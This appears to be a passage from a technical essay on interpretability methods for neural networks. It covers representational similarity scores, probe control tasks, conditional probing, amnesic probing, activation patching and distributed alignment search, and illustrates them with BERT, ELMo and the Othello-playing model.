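The first version computes XOR by subtracting its second hidden unit from its first, and the second version computes it by adding its two hidden units. Both readouts are linear and always right. But the first version's OR and AND units give the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second version's units give the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each representation merges two inputs that the other separates, so no map, linear or nonlinear, can turn either into the other.

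Two networks that both compute XOR perfectly can have a CKA of 0.2 over the four inputs, well below the chance level of 0.6, the average after shuffling the inputs. A simple linear feature doesn't have this problem, because the natural ways of encoding it are all linearly equivalent.

Training can find different solutions to the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting points and got six solutions that fell into two families, whose kernels were nearly uncorrelated. Networks that learn modular addition can also find different solutions, as the "clock" and "pizza" networks do.

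*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two language models can give nearly the same output probabilities and still have entirely dissimilar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constructs two models that have identical representations of the input and almost identical output probabilities, but dissimilar readout vectors for the possible answers.

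### Bracket-matching transformers

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for mismatches between similarity in representation and similarity in behaviour, using networks left unaltered after training. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. It does this mainly with attention in the second layer, which compares vectors called keys and queries that encode each bracket's nesting depth.

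The researchers trained three models at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 dimensions, and compared models of the same width. Wider models had more similar keys and queries, as measured by CKA. But on strings unlike those in training, including more deeply nested ones, the wider models predicted the same next bracket less often.

Three models per width is a small sample, and other similarity scores gave different results for the same models. The similarity of the outputs of the second layer's feed-forward network tracked agreement in predictions much better than the similarity of its keys and queries did. Friedman and colleagues had chosen the keys and queries because they are central to the algorithm, so knowing roughly how a model works was not enough to pick the right representation to compare.

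*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tested whether, when parts of a network are removed, similarity scores follow the change in performance or the change in what a linear probe can decode. Every score it tested was more sensitive to what a probe could decode than to performance.

### Encrypted computation and the theorem about identical information

Cryptography provides an extreme example of the separation between representation and computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In the textbook version of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their product. Fully homomorphic schemes can do this for any combination of additions and multiplications, and so for very complex programs.

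*Representation biases* uses encrypted computation as a limiting case. Every intermediate result is present and affects the output, but the format is designed to be unreadable. Two systems could run the same program with different keys and show almost no similarity by any standard score. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this, and encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses. The need to compute efficiently may be one reason networks develop simpler formats that resemble each other.

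These examples are consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem that representations with identical information about the input support every task equally well, because the theorem assumes ideal readouts. An invertible Q loses no information, so with ideal readouts (x₁, 10·x₂) and (10·x₁, x₂) support the same tasks equally well, despite their CKA of 0.02.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the two XOR representations hold different information but both support XOR perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega found many such cases among trained vision networks. Stitching nearly always preserved at least 95% of the accuracy when two layers could reconstruct each other almost perfectly, but it often worked just as well when they reconstructed each other poorly.

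The theorem assumes that two representations hold identical information. That assumption fails when one network is trained on both an easy and a hard feature and the other only on the easy one. Their similarity score is still high because the hard feature barely affects it. The assumption holds for encryption, because an encrypted representation contains everything the original does. An ideal readout could therefore do equally well with either, but a real network would need the key to use the encrypted one.

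## Checking that a probe's result comes from the model

Probes test the second claim on the ladder, that two models have the same decodable information. But a probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may come from its own training.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a language model on sentences whose words have labels such as noun or verb, and records each word's representation h at one layer. A linear probe computes Ah + b, a vector with one score for each label, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

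Suppose the probe labels 97% of words with the right part of speech. The layer may encode parts of speech in a way that holds for any word, or it may encode only which word is there, and the probe may have memorised that "dog" is a noun. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The risk is greater with more flexible probes. If a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

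### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on random labels. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Draw one label at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common labels more likely than rare ones.
2. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb everywhere.
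3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings and representations, to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word and can only guess the labels of words missing from its training data.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use a word's context. They used about 40,000 training sentences and 45 labels.

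| Representation | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

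On ELMo's first layer, all three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the large nonlinear probe also gets 92.8% of the random labels right, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on the real labels and makes it far more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't improve selectivity.

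Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model. A probe that can memorise 71% of random labels may not have memorised any of the real ones, because those may be easier to read directly from the model's representations. Low selectivity means only that the accuracy could be explained by either the model's representations or the probe's memorisation.

Earlier studies had found that probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech better. However, the linear probe is 5.4 points more selective on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this.

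A more selective probe can also be less accurate. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control randomly assigned each word one of three rules: pick itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned arbitrary rules slightly better than grammar. A simpler probe was more selective, at 6.6, but only 89.0% accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe is sometimes the right choice, because a model may encode a property in a form that simpler probes can't detect.

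### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole approach. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Its representations R depend only on the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about a grammatical property T than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different representations, they can't contain less either:

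I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The left inequality holds because R is a function of S, and the right one because S is then a function of R. The two quantities are therefore equal, whatever the network has learned. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem likewise puts an untrained network on a par with the best vision model.

On this view, there is no difference between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information:

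I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. The most accurate probes usually give the tightest bound, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to prefer simple ones. They also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

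"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" uses a baseline without context. It replaces BERT's representation of a word with a fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. It then estimates how much more information BERT provides, as a share of H(T), the entropy of the labels. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

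The 12% understates BERT's contribution. In English, the total uncertainty about the relation is 4.48 bits. The fastText control leaves 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with the control. The fastText vectors are also learned from text, so they already contain some grammatical information. When the control used only the identity of each word, BERT's advantage was between 12% and 34%, depending on the language.

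Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data, and conclude that researchers need a better way to measure how easily a probe can extract information. That seems right, since a model is itself far from ideal at extracting information from its own representations.

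### When two controls disagree

Another common check is to run the probe on a network with random weights. A good probe should fail there, because the network has learned nothing. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) describes a method that does very well on this check but poorly on the control task.

One study probes GPT-2 by prompting it instead of training a classifier on top of it. The researchers write the question into the text, put a sequence of trained vectors in front of it, and let GPT-2 predict the label as its next word, keeping the model's own weights fixed. For parts of speech, this method was 94.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for a nonlinear probe and 89.6% for a linear one. With random weights in GPT-2, the prompting method fell to 13.1%, barely better than always giving the most common label, while the nonlinear probe still got 47.9% and the linear one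 38.8%.

Prompting looked best on the random network, but on the control task, which assigns each word a random label, it scored 74.5%, higher than either probe. It also had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one.

Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random network. The prompting method's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, and the two probes got worse as well. This contradicts the assumption that performance on a control task comes from the probe alone. A trained model can make words easy to identify, which helps any method that memorises labels for them.

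Testing a probe on a model with random weights shows how much it can learn without a trained model, while training it on random labels shows how much it can memorise from a trained model's representations. If two models differ in selectivity, the difference may therefore arise because one model's representations make the word easier to identify, even if both encode the property equally well.

### Conditional probing

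If word identity is the problem, one solution is to give it to the probe from the start. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B, such as a vector for the word without its context, and another on B together with the representation R. The difference in performance is what R adds. In terms of usable information, with V as the family of permitted probes, it estimates

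I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

This is better than training separate probes on R and B and subtracting their results. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech in 95 of 100 cases, and a layer encodes the part of speech only in the other five. A probe trained on both gets every case right, but a probe trained on the layer alone does much worse than one trained on the word, so subtraction makes the layer look useless.

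The method also counts the layer's computation as a contribution. Suppose the baseline is (x₁, x₂) from the toy example and the layer holds their product, which is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. The layer contains no information that the baseline lacks, so its contribution in Pimentel and colleagues' sense is zero. But a linear probe can determine whether x₁ and x₂ are equal from the product and not from the baseline, so the conditional usable information is one bit.

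Hewitt and colleagues returned to the two ELMo layers. Simple subtraction shows that the first layer provides 0.20 bits of information about broad parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second provides 0.16. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still has a small lead, but giving the probe the word vectors halves the gap, so the earlier suspicion about word identity was partly right. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of what faded was already available from the word vectors, and the part that depends on context persisted through many more layers.

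Conditional probing depends on the choice of baseline, and it only removes shortcuts that the baseline contains.

### Controls for other shortcuts

The same idea works for shortcuts that don't involve words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the representation at each step of the reasoning and inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was wrong. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the representation alone.

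Each probe's performance was measured as the probability that it scores a recovering representation higher than a failed one, which is 0.5 by chance. Over 25 tasks, this probability averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The obvious shortcut here is position, because representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could work out how far along a representation is and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this:

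- The *origin control* gives every position in the reasoning one random label, which is the same for all questions in a task. A probe can learn it only by identifying the position.
- The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among representations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and only the link to particular questions disappears.

For Llama, the probes scored 0.62 on the origin control and 0.55 on the within-position control, both far below 0.84. Qwen's results were similar. The within-position control is more informative because it preserves the exact pattern that a probe could use. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, though one of Qwen's, for questions about causes, did so by only 0.04 and was barely above chance.

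The researchers also split the data by question, so that representations from the same piece of reasoning never appeared in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring representations are so alike that a random split would have let the probe recognise questions from the training set.

### Probing two models

To compare two models, we need to run the whole procedure on each with the same kind of probe, inputs, labels, split and controls. Two accuracies of 97% don't mean much if one probe has a selectivity of 5 and the other 30. A linear probe also has more weights when a model's representations are longer, which gives it more capacity to memorise. Limiting the rank of the probe's weight matrix reduces that capacity. When Hewitt and Liang limited the rank to 10, the linear probe's accuracy on random labels fell from 71.2% to 64.0%, while its accuracy on real labels hardly changed.

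Even if both probes pass, the two models may encode the property in unrelated ways. A stricter test is to train a probe on model A and use it on model B. This needs a map between the two models' representations. Researchers fit a matrix M that predicts A's representations from B's on ordinary text, without any labels for the property. Leaving out a constant, the probe's score is then

w · h_A ≈ w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B

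so the probe for model B has the weights Mᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transfers probes by this rule. Because the map has never seen the labels, a transferred probe can only work if both models encode the property along directions that the map matches up.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia language model worked about as well on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. This is an easy case because the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same text. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) tested whether probes like those used to screen prompts for safety problems transfer between models. Better alignment between two models didn't mean better transfer, so a probe still needs to be tested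 on the new model even when the similarity score is high.

Transferring a probe between models requires its own controls. Both models receive the same sentences, so the map between them will probably match up word identities, and a probe that has only memorised each word's label could then transfer too. Researchers can correct for this by sending the control probe through the same map and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. Mehrafarin and Konstas did the equivalent when they moved probes between tasks within one model. The real probes still scored 0.65 for Llama between different types of task, while the control probes averaged only 0.52 across all pairs of tasks. Transferred accuracy also has to be compared with the score for guessing, as it did for Usama and Chang's probes.

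A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the second model may lack the property or the map may have missed it. For example, if the map can only rotate the representation, the directions with the most variance largely determine the fit, so the map can badly misplace a property that accounts for little of the variance.

### Information the model doesn't need

Both toy networks would pass all of these tests for x₂, even though Network 1 never uses it. Selectivity can show that information comes from the model, but not that the model uses it.

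Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same gap in trained language networks. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Then they probed all the networks for tense, using different verbs to train and test the probe so that it couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

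In one typical design, the probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on the network that did not need tense for its task and 82.9% accurate on the ordinary network. Guessing would give 50%. The results were much the same for whether the subject or the object was singular.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%. This was still above chance, and still about the same whether or not the network could have used tense.

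Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on an artificial task, which was to detect whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded less about the c. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason that networks retain information the task doesn't require.

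These experiments don't rule out that the unneeded property affects the output. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond to the present tense in some arbitrary way.

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. They often train linear classifiers to tell from brain scans what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the brain represents. They object mainly that a classifier will use any difference it can find, including differences that the brain ignores. In one study, classifiers decoded motion direction with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from area MT, although most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Decoding can also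 miss information that the brain contains. Scans of certain face-sensitive areas in macaques didn't reveal whose face the animal saw, but recordings from single cells did.

One response is to look for a connection with behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, trained classifiers to distinguish animate from inanimate objects using small regions of the brain. If the brain relies on the same information, people should be quicker to categorise objects that lie further from the classifier's boundary. In the first of two datasets, the classifiers succeeded at 11,745 locations, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times at only 6,410 of them, and only for animate objects. In the second, the classifiers succeeded at 8,824 locations and distance predicted reaction times at 2,015. Classifiers trained to distinguish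 humans from animals succeeded at 4,863 locations, but distance did not predict reaction times at any of them.

Grootswagers and colleagues point out that even a successful prediction doesn't establish a causal link, since a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Testing for a causal link is hard in human subjects, but in an artificial network researchers can remove the information and see whether the output changes.

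## Checking that a model uses the information

Interventions either remove a piece of information from a model or replace it with the corresponding information from another input. Removal is easier, but replacement is a stricter test because it has to produce a particular output, not just a worse one.

### Removing the information

A linear probe gives a direction to start from. If w is a vector of length 1 along that direction, then

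h′ = h − (w · h)w

is the representation h with everything along w taken out. Researchers call this projecting out the direction. In the toy networks, silencing x₂ meant projecting out (0, 1). Most properties spread over several directions, and researchers then project out all of them.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

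1. Train a probe to confirm that the representation contains the property.
2. Project out the directions that carry the property, and confirm that a new probe fails.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its main task.
4. Compare this loss with the loss from projecting out the same number of random directions.
5. Add the correct labels for the property to the altered representation and see whether performance recovers.

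Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT and found, as Hu and colleagues note, that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the information affects the model's behaviour.

The result depends on how the researcher finds the directions. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then projects out the directions the classifier used. It repeats this on what remains until a new classifier can no longer predict the property. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, the one from the average representation of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably leaves no linear information about the property.

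Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared all three on BERT. The unaltered model filled in hidden words correctly 57.0% of the time.

| Property removed | Method | Directions projected out | Accuracy without the property (%) | Accuracy without as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | INLP | 738 | 17.0 | 9.2 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 48.2 | 56.5 |
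| Detailed part of speech (45 labels) | INLP | 900 | 13.9 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 34.2 | 56.7 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| Broad part of speech (12 labels) | INLP | 240 | 33.3 | 54.3 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 48.6 | 56.9 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 50.4 | 56.7 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results don't show whether BERT uses them. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so some of the 900 projections must overlap. Even so, they reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data from 760 to 320. With the other two methods, random removal had little effect, while removing the property lowered the score by 6.5 to 22.8 points.

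This is good evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but the control matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the change to the representations. Projecting out 41 random directions left the representations with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means they point the same way. Mean projection for grammatical relations lowered the similarity to 0.81. Some of the extra loss may come from this larger change.

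The comparison also illustrates that the information a probe reads most accurately isn't necessarily the information the model relies on most. Probes read the broad parts of speech most accurately, at 84.4%, and grammatical relations least accurately, at 72.9%. But removing the broad parts of speech with mean projection lowered BERT's performance by 8.4 points, while removing the relations lowered it by 12.4. The comparison is rough because the broad parts of speech have fewer labels, which makes the probe's task easier and leaves fewer directions to remove.

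Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy to between 62% and 67%, above the original 57.0%. The labels must have done more than undo the loss, which makes this check hard to interpret. LEACE also guarantees the removal of only linear information, so the later layers, which are nonlinear, may still recover a property that no linear probe can find.

### Replacing the information

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and records its activity at one place, such as one layer at one word. They then run the model on another input, the base, replace the activity at that place with the recording, and let the rest of the network produce an output.

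In an interchange intervention, the researcher also predicts what answer the swap will produce. To do this, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, with named intermediate variables, and swaps one variable's value between the same two inputs in the algorithm. If the model follows the algorithm and the researcher has found where the model represents that variable, both swaps should lead to the same answer. Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this method.

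Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use multiple-choice questions as an example. The base question asks what colour coconuts are, with options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. In the source question, the options are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. If the activity copied from the source question carries the position of the right answer, the model should answer the coconut question with A, the fourth label. If the activity carries the letter itself, the model should answer D, and if it has no effect, the answer should stay C. Removing the activity could not separate these possibilities as clearly.

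### Distributed alignment search

A model may spread one variable over many entries of a representation and use each entry for several variables. Swapping individual entries then mixes the variables up. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, deal with this by rotating the representation before the swap. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), has three steps for each intervention:

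1. Rotate the base and source representations in the same way.
2. Copy a chosen set of the rotated entries from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the model.

If P is the projection onto the chosen directions and I is the identity matrix, the new representation is

h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

The search adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

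Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means true, and the network is right for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If we copy p from the source, both values are true, so the algorithm outputs true.

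The base representation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source is (0.60, 1.28). If we copy only h₁, we get (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which means false, although the algorithm predicts true. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so this mismatch doesn't show that the network departs from the algorithm. Rotating back by 20 degrees turns the two representations into (0, 1) and (1, 1), with p in the first entry and q in the second. Copying the first entry now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when we restore the rotation. The output is then 0.08, which means true, as the algorithm predicts.

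There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. Copying h₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of them, and copying p after the rotation gives it for all 16. The wrong alignment, h₁, therefore has an accuracy of 94%, but always answering false would score 75%, so interchange intervention accuracy should be compared with a baseline, as a probe's accuracy should.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a network to compare two pairs of objects. It should answer true if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false if only one does, as in (A, B, C, C). They proposed that the network works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. DAS reached 100% in the first layer, while the best search over groups of individual entries reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS was near the chance level of 50%. An alternative algorithm that stores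 only the first object scored about 50% in every layer.

Even a perfect score may not show what the variable represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". At the ninth layer, swapping the directions identified with "the first word implies the second" gave the predicted answer every time. But a further rotation split those directions into a part for each word, and swapping the parts separately was 97% to 98% accurate. BERT seems to have stored the two words there, but not yet the relation between them. Splitting the equality variable the same way gave only about 50% accuracy, so that network had computed a relation.

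### The Othello board

The best-known case with evidence from both probes and interventions is a model that plays Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a language model on lists of Othello moves without showing it the board or giving it the rules. Keeping track of where the discs are would help the model predict legal moves.

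The researchers trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were very accurate, while linear probes did poorly. They then altered the model's activity so that it corresponded to a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit that board. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the rules of Othello determine which moves the edit should add or remove.

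*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes read this accurately by the fourth layer. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, not because the model stores the board in a complicated way. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. A disc is black when m·t = 1, and no linear probe can compute that product from m and t.

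The interventions became simpler too. Researchers could change the predicted moves by shifting the representation along the linear probe's directions, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited only one layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the process in two steps: the model updates its record of the board, then uses that record to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also finds evidence that they learn the board.

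Othello is a favourable case for such a result because nearly everything the model has to predict depends on the board, the researchers know the board exactly, and they can use the rules to predict the effect of every edit. None of this holds for most properties of ordinary text.

### Readable before it has an effect

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined when information becomes readable during training and when changing it starts to affect the model's answers. The study tested six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The tasks were controlled choices between answers, some with distracting cues or a strong prior expectation to overcome.

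For each model and point in training, Xun compared:

- how well a linear probe could read the right answer from an internal layer;
- how well the model's own output scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones;
- how much the output changed when Xun pushed the representation along the probe's direction, compared with equally large pushes in random directions.

The probes scored at least 0.99 from training step 1,000 onwards, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the largest model's output scores started at 0.52 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It helped in one of the other five and did harm in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance, so these five results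 are weak evidence.

The early results are unsurprising, since a model that can't yet do a task would make little use of the answer. The later results are more informative, because the output scores of the model with 2.8 billion parameters eventually reached 0.97 and pushing along the probe's direction still had no clear effect. Xun concludes that a direction can work well for reading information from a model but poorly for controlling it.

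The models may still have used the information. If a layer holds two copies of x₂ and the readout uses only the second, a probe could rely entirely on the first. Pushing activations along the probe's direction then wouldn't change the output, even though the model depends on x₂. Muratore and Mathis cite several studies in which the directions for reading a concept differ from those for changing it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found the reverse in the middle layers of vision transformers, where information was hard to decode but still affected the output. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) also cites work on directions that steer a model but can't be decoded.

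The study has other limits. The edits were small and affected one place at a time. The grid has no untrained model, so we can't tell whether the answer was readable before training began, which may well be the case if the prompt makes it obvious. Xun also set in advance two hypotheses about how the onset of control would shift with model size and training time, and the results didn't settle either one. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found weaker effects in the same direction, which count as weak support under Xun's own rules. Still, Xun is right to warn, above all, that a probe's accuracy is no reason to expect its direction to control the output.

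### Damage and compensation

An intervention can change the output by damaging something other than the property it targets. The random directions in amnesic probing are one check for this. Another is to measure abilities that should have stayed the same. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving an intervention two scores, one for whether it changed the target property completely and one for whether it left other properties alone. For example, changing a subject from singular to plural should change the verb from "is" to "are", but should not change whether another noun in the sentence is singular or plural.

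They also point out that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the model's own. So they drop the probe and push the representation in whatever direction most raises the model's score for "are" relative to "is". This makes the intervention more reliable but weaker evidence that the model uses the information, because a direction chosen for producing "are" will tend to produce it whether or not the model normally uses that direction to store the subject's number.

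Compensation can cause the opposite error. A component may matter a great deal in normal operation even though switching it off changes the output only slightly. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers switched off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. The amount of compensation varied between inputs.

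When a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. In a study that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers briefly silenced this activity in one half, and it soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Researchers had to silence both halves to show that either could restore the other. In an artificial network, they can likewise remove suspected backups together, or measure activity immediately after the edit as well as at the output.

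One cause can also mask another even when the network does not compensate for the change. In the "p and q" network, changing p from false to true has no effect while q is false, and in a network that computes "p or q", removing p has no effect while q is true. A researcher who tests only such inputs will wrongly conclude that the network does not use p. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing bases and sources for which the proposed algorithm predicts a change. They should report those cases separately, because an average over all pairs can hide the problem, as the score of 15 out of 16 did.

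### Activity the model never produces

An intervention may put the network in a state that no input would cause. Setting x₂ to 0 does this in the toy networks, where x₂ is always +1 or −1. Copying only part of the activity from a real input can also do this, because the result may be a new combination. In the "p and q" network, copying h₁ produces (0.60, 0.94), which is not one of the four representations that the four possible inputs produce. The network's behavior in such a state is weak evidence of how it normally works.

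DAS can also create internal states that the model doesn't produce naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS assumes each variable has its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others, with a further set for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. If two variables always go together in real inputs, swapping only one creates a combination that never occurs in those inputs. The swap can then succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to how the model ordinarily uses the information. We can check for this problem by measuring how far the altered representation is from any that the model produces naturally.

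In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a particularly misleading version of this problem. Suppose one direction correlates with a property but has no effect on the output, and another would affect the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. If researchers swap in values from another input along a mixture of the two, a difference in the first direction activates the second. The output then changes as predicted, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, replied that an intervention that uses a direction with no effect of its own is not necessarily flawed.

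### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A rotation is a restricted kind of map. A model may store a variable in a nonlinear form, which would be a reason to allow more flexible maps. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any restriction on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two.

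The main assumptions are that each input has its own representation and that, for every output, some representation produces it. An unrestricted map can then identify the inputs from their representations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and return a representation that makes the network produce that answer. The map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Pimentel and colleagues based their argument about probes on the same idea, that a representation that identifies its input contains all the information in that input.

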